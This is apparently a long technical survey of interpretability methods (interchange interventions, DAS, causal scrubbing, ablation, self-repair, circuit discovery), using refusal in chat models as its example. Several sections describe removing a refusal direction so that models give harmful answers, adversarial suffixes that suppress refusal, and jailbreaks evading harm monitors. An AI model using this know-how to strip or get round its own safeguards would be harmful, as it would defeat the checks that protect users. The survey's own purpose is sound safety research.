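When $c = 1$ in the base, we learn nothing from swapping $N$, because $c$ alone is enough to make the output 1. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of tests that compare what happened with what would have happened after a change. On the input $(1, 1, 1)$, setting either $N$ or $c$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither looks like a cause when tested alone. The same would happen in a model with two separate mechanisms that can each produce a refusal, and a researcher would have to swap both at once to see that they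 matter.

A single swap can also give a misleading estimate of how much a component matters. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect researchers usually estimate with activation patching includes interactions with other components as well as the patched component's own effect. The small network has such an interaction between $N$ and the other parts, because raising $N$ from 0 to 1 changes the output only when $b = 1$ and $c = 0$.

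### What a score allows a researcher to conclude

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and for a large network it almost always fails somewhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, which requires three choices: a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that turns the similarities into one number. IIA scores each output by whether it matches exactly, then averages the scores. A researcher could instead report the worst case. By that measure the hypothesis about $N$ fails completely, because some swaps give the opposite of the predicted output.

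An IIA of 87.5% means that the high-level model correctly predicts the results of seven out of eight swaps drawn in the same way. It doesn't mean that the neuron stores 87.5% of $a \text{ AND } b$, or that the explanation is correct for 87.5% of inputs. The failures all occur when the base and source have different values of $b$, so they aren't random. A pattern like this may point to a better hypothesis, as it does here, or to a condition under which the original one is good enough.

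Erik Jenner and co-authors, who compared several ways of testing explanations, point out that IIA checks only the final output, while constructive abstraction requires every intermediate variable to match. An explanation can therefore get a perfect IIA score even if it contains steps that the network does not perform, as long as those steps never affect the output. A score of 100% on all possible swaps establishes constructive abstraction if the high-level model has a single intermediate variable, but not if it has several.

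An explanation with several variables also needs tests that swap more than one at a time. Jenner and co-authors constructed a network that outputs the majority vote of five identical units, and a false explanation that gives the units different roles. The explanation correctly predicts the result of every swap of one variable, and only simultaneous swaps show that it is false. For a small task with 81 possible inputs, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count $81^2 = 6{,}561$ ways to swap one variable and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ ways to swap two variables from separate sources. A language model has too many possible combinations of prompts to test them all, so researchers have to sample them.

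### Learning which directions to swap

So far, each variable has corresponded to a whole neuron or head. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which this assumption fails. Their network computes the AND of two binary inputs by rotating them through 20° and adding the results:

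$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores $x_1$ and $h_2$ stores $x_2$. The base input $(0, 1)$ gives the state $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and the source input $(1, 1)$ gives $h_1 = 0.60$. Replacing the base's $h_1$ with the source's makes the sum 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the hypothesis predicts "true". If the researcher first rotates the state back by 20°, the first coordinate equals $x_1$ exactly and every swap gives the predicted output. The network therefore stores the two inputs along two separate directions, each of which combines both neurons.

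Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix and let $D$ select the rotated coordinates assigned to a variable. The swap replaces the base state with

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only $R$, by gradient descent, until the outputs after swaps match the ones the high-level model predicts. When the variable occupies a single direction $v$, the formula becomes

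$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + (v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

To test a refusal direction, a researcher could take a harmless request as the base and a harmful one as the source. The swap replaces the harmless request's position along $v$ with the harmful request's position and leaves the rest of its state unchanged. If refusal depends only on that position, the model should refuse the harmless request.

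The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), removes the second choice by learning a mask that determines how many dimensions each variable occupies. The paper applied the method to Alpaca, a chat model.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and should output "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Their high-level model first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, while a search over groups of whole neurons reached 60%. An alternative high-level model, which stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step, scored about 50%, no better than chance. These are the best results of three runs, measured on the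 same swaps used to train DAS, so new swaps might give lower scores.

They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. DAS found a part of BERT's internal state that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation split this part into representations of the two words, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. So the network had stored both words there and could have worked out the relation between them later. The same check on the object-matching network scored about 50%, so that network does seem to compute whether a pair matches. A subspace that behaves like a variable for "this request is harmful" needs the same check, since it may store only the topic and the requested action.

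A search can also find an alignment by chance. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the object-matching task no better than guessing, IIA stayed at chance for small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Researchers using DAS should therefore run the same search on an untrained network of the same size and calculate the final score on new swaps. The restriction of DAS to rotations also matters, because a flexible enough non-linear map can fit almost any algorithm to a network. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of four tasks and five models for comparing methods on common problems.

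### Resampling everything the explanation leaves out

In the 64-pair test, the path that carried $b$ directly to the output belonged to the leftover group. The test never changed it separately, although the hypothesis implied that it didn't matter. Causal scrubbing tests such implications directly. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replaces every internal state that the explanation allows it to replace:

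- A part aligned with a variable receives its state from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
- A part with no role in the explanation receives its state from any random input.

The algorithm starts at the output and repeats these replacements all the way back to the inputs. If the explanation is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

For the hypothesis that $N$ stores $a \text{ AND } b$, scrubbing takes the state of $N$ from an input with the same value of $a \text{ AND } b$, takes the direct $b$ signal from a random input, and keeps $c$. Mistakes are possible only when $c = 0$. In that case, if $a \text{ AND } b$ is true, the random $b$ is 0 half the time and the output is wrong. If $a \text{ AND } b$ is false, the output is wrong when the new $N$ is 1, which has a probability of 1/3, and the random $b$ is also 1, which has a probability of 1/2. The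 share of wrong answers over all inputs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}\right) = \tfrac{1}{8}.$$

If the researcher replaced only the state of $N$, the share would be 1/24. Two thirds of the errors appear only because scrubbing also resamples the direct path, which the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

The choice of measure can hide these errors. Jenner and co-authors note that causal scrubbing compares averages before and after the replacements, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In this example they cancel exactly, and the average output stays at 5/8 after scrubbing although one answer in eight is wrong. The standard remedy is to measure the loss against the correct answer for each input. For refusal, the equivalent is to compare the model with and without scrubbing on each prompt.

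Redwood Research tried the method on two small transformers. The first decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced, and increasingly detailed explanations of it recovered between 88% and 72% of its performance. On this scale, 100% is the loss of the original model and 0% is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. The second model contains induction heads. The standard account of how they work, a two-head circuit that appears in most introductions to the field, recovered only 35%. The researchers reached 86% after they revised the account to let the induction head match three tokens instead of one, let information from the first layer reach it by additional routes, and treat three other heads separately.

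A high score is weak evidence for an explanation that leaves out almost nothing. Jenner and co-authors point out that an explanation always passes if it includes every part of the model and all of its information, because the test then has nothing to replace. Anyone who reports a scrubbing score should also report how much the explanation allowed the test to replace.

The method's developers later became sceptical. One of them wrote that the group had given up interpretability research because of the method's negative results, and doubted that anyone had produced a highly faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another comment on the work expressed confusion about how to interpret the percentages. A researcher who applied causal scrubbing to small networks trained on modular arithmetic found that the existing explanation held up well, so the method doesn't reject every explanation.

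### Choosing the inputs

All these tests depend on which inputs the researcher uses. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal in the test data. The network copies $x_1$ into an internal unit, outputs that unit's value, and never uses $x_2$.

Someone now proposes that $x_2$ determines the internal unit, which determines the output. On the inputs $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, this explanation predicts every value correctly. It also predicts the effect of setting the internal unit to 0 or 1, because the output does follow that unit. It therefore meets the definition of a causal abstraction on these inputs, even though $x_2$ does not determine the internal unit. On the input $(1, 0)$, it predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1.

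Restricting the explanation to cases where $x_1 = x_2$ makes its predictions correct, but it still attributes the output to an input that the network ignores. Testing more inputs helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because for any finite set of tested inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on another input. Any conclusion about new inputs therefore relies on the assumption that the tested inputs resemble them in the ways that matter.

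Redwood Research acknowledges the same limit for causal scrubbing, which cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every harmful request in a study of refusal mentions a weapon and no harmless request does, a variable for "mentions a weapon" will pass the test for a "harmful" variable. To separate the two, the data should also include harmless questions about weapons in a museum and harmful requests about fraud.

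Swaps can break some correlations by themselves. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the 64-pair example, only four inputs and 16 pairs remain, but the hypothesis that $N$ stores $a \text{ AND } b$ still fails on two of those pairs. The source can set $N$ to 1 while the base keeps $b$ at 0, which shows that $b$ enters after $N$. In the puzzle, however, the confusion is about what determines the internal unit, and swapping that unit cannot resolve it.

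Testing on only one kind of case can also make an incomplete explanation look complete. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that uses a rule of thumb and a second mechanism that suppresses it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule works, the second mechanism only hurts performance. If the researcher tests only those inputs, removing that mechanism can offset the performance lost to real gaps in the explanation. Similarly, a study of refusal that used only blatantly harmful requests could miss whatever stops the model from refusing harmless ones.

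### States the network never produces

When $a$ and $b$ are always equal, the hypothesis about $N$ fails only in a state where $N = 1$ and $b = 0$, which no input in the data produces. The explanation is never wrong on a real input, so whether this failure counts against it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who plans to edit $N$ needs to know what will happen in that state, but a person studying how the network works on ordinary inputs may learn about a mechanism that never operates on those inputs.

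Most interchange interventions can put a network into a combination of states that never occurs naturally. The swapped part's state comes from one input and the rest of the network's state comes from another, so a later part that combines them can receive a signal it would never normally get. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such combined states divergent. For example, suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius $r$. A swap can combine the first coordinate of its rightmost point with the second coordinate of its top point, and the result lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle.

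Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with their reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into a small number of learned features), and Boundless DAS. All three caused a measurable shift, even where they changed behaviour as intended.

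They also constructed a network in which an intervention gives the expected result for the wrong reason. A layer with four activations feeds three hidden units, and the network answers A if any of the units is active:

$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ z_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \\ z_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Inputs of class A produce the state $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, which activates $z_1$ or $z_2$. Inputs of class B produce $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, neither of which activates any unit. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network now answers A, as a researcher would hope. But the only active unit is $z_3$, which no natural input activates. If the researcher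 moves the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, all three units are inactive and the network no longer answers A.

This matters for refusal because researchers often find a refusal direction by subtracting one average activation from another. If adding that difference makes a model refuse, the refusal could come from a part of the network that is not involved when the model refuses a real request.

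A divergent state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a signal from the context to their example. The altered state still leads to answer A when the signal is below 0.75. When the signal is between 0.75 and 1, it leads to C, although no natural state would do so in that range. A researcher who tested the intervention only with weak signals would miss this effect.

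Divergence is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network. For example, if the next weight matrix maps a change in the activations to zero, the change cannot affect anything that depends only on that matrix's output. Researchers sometimes want to create unnatural states, because the most direct way to show that a direction has no effect on the network is to push activations along it. Grant and colleagues conclude that whether divergence is a problem depends on the claim being tested, and they do not have a general method for identifying the harmful cases.

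Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and repeat the intervention in different contexts. Researchers can also check whether it activates units that stay silent on natural inputs. To reduce divergence, they can add a term to the DAS training objective that penalises swapped states for differing from natural states with the same high-level values. In the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes that DAS had not trained on. Nobody has shown the same benefit for refusal. Grant and colleagues also caution that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

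## Removing parts of a network to see whether the behaviour needs them

An ablation removes the contribution of part of a network, or replaces it with a value that should contain no information about the current input. An interchange intervention instead gives the part the state it had on another input. Ablation needs no high-level model, so researchers often use it first, but the results are easy to misread. A behaviour can survive the loss of the component that was producing it, or disappear because the ablation damaged the whole network.

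### Four kinds of ablation

Let $a(x)$ be the output of a component, such as an attention head, on input $x$. Three kinds of ablation replace this output with something else:

$$\text{zero: } 0 \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) \qquad \text{resample: } a(x')$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is a reference set of inputs and $x'$ is a random input. Directional ablation changes the network's state $h$ instead of one component's output. It removes the position along a direction $r$ of length one:

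$$h' = h - (r^\top h)\,r$$

All four keep the weights fixed and let the change affect later layers, but they differ in how much of the original signal they preserve.

Zero ablation removes everything a component writes, including any part that is the same on every input. Suppose a head adds 4 along a refusal direction on every request, other components add 3 more when the request is harmful, and the model refuses when the total is above 5. A harmful request totals 7, so the model refuses. Zero ablation of the head lowers the total to 3, and the model complies. Mean and resample ablation replace the head's output with one that also adds 4, so the model still refuses. The results differ because refusal needs the constant the head adds but doesn't depend on anything the head computes about the request.

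Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output and removes the variation between inputs, but the average can be a value the component never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by using the component's output on another input, but that output may give later layers false information instead of only removing information. The result also depends on which input is drawn, so researchers have to average over many draws.

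Directional ablation leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged at the point where it acts. Along $r$, however, it is a zero ablation, and zero need not be a neutral position. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale that shows the problem. Take two matched inputs, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording. If a component has the value $a$ on the current input and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing $a$ with $v$ delivers the dose

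$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the signal unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 replaces it with its value on the partner input. The table shows these doses for a signal that is 5 on the harmful request and 3 on the harmless one.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the harmful request | Dose on the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
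| Zero | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Mean of a balanced set | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of a set that is three-quarters harmful | 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample from the harmful request | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from the harmless request | 3 | −1 | +1 |

In this example, zero ablation makes both requests look more harmless than any real request. If the model then complies, it may be responding to a strong false signal rather than a missing one. Ahmad and colleagues point out that mean ablation is close to neutral only on average. The formula for the dose divides by the difference between the two inputs, so a pair that the component barely distinguishes can receive a very large dose. Anyone who removes a refusal direction should therefore check where zero lies relative to the usual positions of harmful and harmless requests.

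### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, which ablation tests. It is sufficient if supplying its signal produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent, which researchers test by adding the signal. The two properties can come apart, as they do for two heads, A and B, that affect refusal in different ways:

| The model refuses when | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Add A's signal to a harmless request |
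|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both active | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| A or B is active | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |

Each of the two heads is necessary but not sufficient when the behaviour requires both, and sufficient but not necessary when either one is enough.

Adding a signal shows only that it is sufficient to produce the behaviour while the rest of the network runs normally. To test whether a circuit is sufficient by itself, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Both results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

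### Testing a refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied both tests to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones (the difference of means). Repeating this at different points in the network gave many candidate directions. They chose one by its effect on separate validation prompts, then evaluated it on new prompts.

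To test necessity, they used 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models normally refused. Removing the direction reduced refusals, and the models produced harmful answers. To test sufficiency, they added the difference between the averages to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

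A third experiment changed only the prompt, without intervening inside the network. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. In the smallest Qwen model, the suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. This is useful evidence that the direction matters, though it comes from one suffix and one model.

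Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They selected each direction because it worked, so the experiments don't rule out other directions that would also have worked. The experiments also don't establish what each direction represents, which could be harm or danger rather than refusal. Because the researchers found a separate direction in each model, the result does not show that separately trained models share one.

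### One direction, several directions or two stages

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions that pass the same tests. They used optimisation rather than averaging activations, rewarding an effect on refusal and penalising changes to the answers to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of refusal directions, each consisting of several perpendicular directions and all their combinations with non-negative weights. Cones with up to five dimensions affected refusal in every model they tested. However, the weakest of the 256 directions sampled from each cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

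The existence of a cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions can be successive steps of one mechanism, in which case removing the first also prevents the network from writing the second. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction when they removed a direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. Activations in later layers became less aligned with the difference-of-means direction, and removing the difference-of-means direction likewise reduced their alignment with the perpendicular one.

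They therefore introduced a stricter condition. Directions $r$ and $s$ are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged. At every layer $\ell$,

$$\cos(h_\ell, s) = \cos(h_\ell^{-r}, s) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, r) = \cos(h_\ell^{-s}, r),$$

where $h_\ell^{-r}$ is the state after removing $r$. They found several directions that approximately satisfied this condition and affected refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more compliance, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the difference-of-means direction.

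This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than the position $V$ along a single direction. If the rest of the state didn't matter once $V$ was known, an intervention that left $V$ unchanged could not change whether the model refuses. But the experiment doesn't strictly fix $V$, because the condition concerns alignment on the last token of the prompt and holds only approximately.

An optimised direction might also work through a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, like the silent unit in Grant and colleagues' example. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for adversarial suffixes that reduced alignment with one of the independent directions. They found some, which shows that input text can change alignment with that direction. The suffixes made the model comply 36% of the time, but the search also rewarded compliance directly, so they may have worked partly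 by other means.

Some of the disagreement about the number of directions comes from counting different outcomes as refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that this is because the different kinds share a core set of features, while additional features specific to each kind affect the style of the refusal. One coarse variable could therefore be nearly enough to predict whether a model refuses, but not what it says when it does.

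Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, that a direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests may mix two variables. The model could separately represent that a request is harmful and that it is going to refuse. According to the survey in *Minionese* (2026), they took the harmfulness direction from activations on the instruction itself and the refusal direction from activations on the tokens that follow it.

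Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues add that a model may refuse an instruction it judges harmless.

These results suggest two stages, in which a judgement of harmfulness influences a later decision to refuse. If Arditi and colleagues' direction captures the second stage, it could still predict refusal well, but it would be a poor basis for a monitor meant to detect harmful requests even when a jailbreak has stopped the model from refusing them.

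It is less clear whether the harmfulness signal would remain in that situation. *Minionese* describes jailbreaks that suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026), which introduces a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins its answer. Each account could be correct for different jailbreaks.

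Harmfulness may be too coarse a variable. The study *harmfulness directions in olmo* finds that, in the open OLMo model, the directions for different categories of harm are related but do not converge on a single direction. It also warns that a direction can separate familiar test prompts by their superficial wording and then fail on new ones.

### When other components compensate

Redundancy like that of heads A and B can hide a component's importance. Later components can also hide it, because they often change their output after an ablation in a way that partly restores the behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair.

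*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how changing one layer's output affects later layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that completed 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers resampled the output of one attention layer at a time and recorded two changes in the score of the model's preferred token. The direct effect is the change when everything else keeps its original output, and the total effect is the change when later layers can respond. The total effect was often much smaller than the direct effect, whereas it would usually be at least as large if later layers merely passed on the damage.

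Compensation was strongest for ablations at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Another attention layer provided part of this by increasing its contribution. The rest came from late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. The model showed this self-repair even though it had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair.

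*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ablation can mislead. It studies a well-known circuit that the small language model GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three heads that chiefly write the correct name reduces this lead only to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

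To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure how much a head's importance grows once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

Here $S$ is the set of main heads and $u$ is any other head. This score ranks a backup head above an unrelated one 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. The researcher has to know $S$ already. Agreement with measured self-repair was also much weaker elsewhere, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, though the correlation was positive in 11.

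Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation seen after an ablation is already present in the intact network. On their account, some components constantly oppose others, and ablating a component also ends the opposition to it. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that becomes active only when another fails. For a component that adds 10 to a token's score, the table compares a counterweight that always cancels 70% of this with a backup that starts only after the component is completely removed.

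| What compensates | Score with the component intact | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 10 − 7 = 3 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Full removal lowers the score by 3 in both cases. Removing half of the signal distinguishes them, because it lowers the score by 1.5 with the counterweight and by 5 with the backup.

Ahmad and colleagues ran graded tests of this kind on four chat models that judged whether statements were true. They identified one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer, then varied the strength of the signal from those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 directions later in the network. For 68 directions, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the signal's strength, with 52 opposing the original signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to the results at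 three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. The study covers a single task and measured directions associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ for other behaviours.

Components often oppose each other in ordinary operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote in five of the seven model families they examined. The reversal grew when they amplified the earlier layer's output and shrank when they reduced it. When they removed that output completely, some layers wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which would not happen if they merely cancelled part of it. Patrawala and colleagues caution that this extreme intervention puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

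*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the most recent measurements, which show both kinds of response together. Removing ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another, increased the contribution from backup heads, while the heads that normally suppress copied tokens lost almost all of their effect. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so at least part of that response must depend on other routes.

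The small drop is the component's true net contribution in the intact model if a counterweight explains it, but underestimates what the component was doing if a dormant backup does. For refusal, a researcher who removes a head and sees no change should also remove it together with likely substitutes, or remove it while holding later components at their original outputs. Gong and colleagues used the second method to confirm that the backup heads were responsible for the repair. Preventing those heads from responding lowered the lead of the correct name by a further 0.57.

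### When the ablation damages something else

A large effect can be just as misleading. If an ablation makes a model produce nonsense, its refusal rate falls to zero even though it has not complied with any request. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which nonsense would not contain, so they also used a second model to judge whether each answer was harmful. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues discard responses that fail an automatic check for repetition and for copying the prompt.

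Testing the altered model on unrelated tasks can reveal damage that does not affect the fluency of its text. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within the expected range of variation for all but two models. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test is close to the subject of refusal because it includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes.

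That explanation is probably incomplete. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimised directions affected refusal about as strongly as the difference-of-means direction but lowered TruthfulQA scores 40% less on average. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-of-means direction lowered the score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised one lowered it to 51.4. The difference-of-means ablation therefore removed some information that was not needed for refusal.

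Removing random components is another control, but they have to be comparable to the ones under study. Most heads matter little, so any chosen head will usually look important next to a random one. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched their main heads in depth and in how much removing them harmed the task and changed the overall output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, so the network's response depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much damage the removal did.

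They also measured how much each ablation changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. One rival method picks the heads with the largest effect once the main heads are gone. It came closest to reproducing how strongly the full model responds to losing the main heads, so a researcher who looked only at the task would have preferred it. But removing its chosen heads changed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the heads chosen by growth in importance.

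Rescaling can create false effects too. Layer normalisation adjusts the size of the whole state, so removing one large contribution can amplify all the others even if no component responds to the removal. Researchers can rule this out by reusing the scaling factors from the intact run. When Gong and colleagues did this, their method separated backup heads from other heads even better, so rescaling had not created the result.

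Removing a random direction is a weak control because it barely changes the activations. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, whereas a difference-of-means direction usually accounts for far more. A fairer control for refusal would remove the difference in mean activations between two groups of requests that differ in some other way, such as topic or length, and check that this changes the activations about as much as removing the refusal direction does.

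## Checking whether other explanations fit the same network

Two research groups could study refusal in the same model and report different circuits, either because they found two mechanisms or because they described one mechanism in two ways. Ablations and interchange interventions don't always show which is true, because both circuits can pass these tests. This problem, where several incompatible explanations pass the same tests on one network, is called non-identifiability. Researchers have to deal with it before they compare separately trained networks, or they could mistake a difference in the analysis for a difference between the training runs.

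### How automated methods choose edges

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, patching or ablating one component at a time. Most language models have too many connections, or edges, for that. Even Pythia-410M, a small open model, has 80,581 edges if each attention head and MLP block counts as a node. Most studies therefore use an algorithm to select the circuit's edges.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and co-authors introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and tries to remove one edge at a time. It needs pairs of prompts: a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that lacks the relevant information. To remove the edge from component $u$ to component $v$, ACDC gives $v$ the output that $u$ has on the corrupted prompt. Let $D(C)$ be the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities of circuit $C$ are from those of the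 full model. ACDC discards edge $e$ if

$$D(C \setminus \{e\}) - D(C) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

Each edge ACDC removes affects its later tests, so it can find different circuits in the same network when run on different samples of prompts. Suppose two edges carry the same signal, either one is enough, and the removal threshold $\tau$ is 0.001. On one sample, removing the first edge raises the metric by 0.0009, so ACDC discards it and then keeps the second. On another, removing the first edge raises the metric by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps it and can discard the second.

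ACDC has to run the network for every edge it tests, so faster methods estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching measures how steeply an output score $M$ changes with an activation $a$, and assumes that this slope stays constant all the way to the replacement value $a + \delta$:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the formula to edges. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients by averaging the slopes at several points between the clean and the corrupted input. Both methods average each edge's score over the prompts, rank the edges, and add the highest-ranked ones until the circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour, often 80%. Since they score each edge separately, they can select an edge that leads into a component without selecting any that leads out of it.

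### When slopes mislead

A slope is a good guide only if the output changes roughly in a straight line. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true effect and $H$ describes how the output score curves as the activation changes. Most of the curvature came from computations later in the network, not from the patched component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so earlier corrections that used only the component's curvature could not work.

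Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate helps identify unreliable estimates. A ratio near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a ratio near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. A researcher can then screen every component with little compute and correct only the doubtful ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

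The error can be much worse when the score is the loss that training minimised. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which is mainly about how the internal coordinates of separately trained networks differ, McCann (2026) ablated each of the six layers of a fully trained Pythia-70M. Attribution patching's predictions were 10 to 100 times too small and had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. In five tiny transformers trained on sequences of brackets, the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

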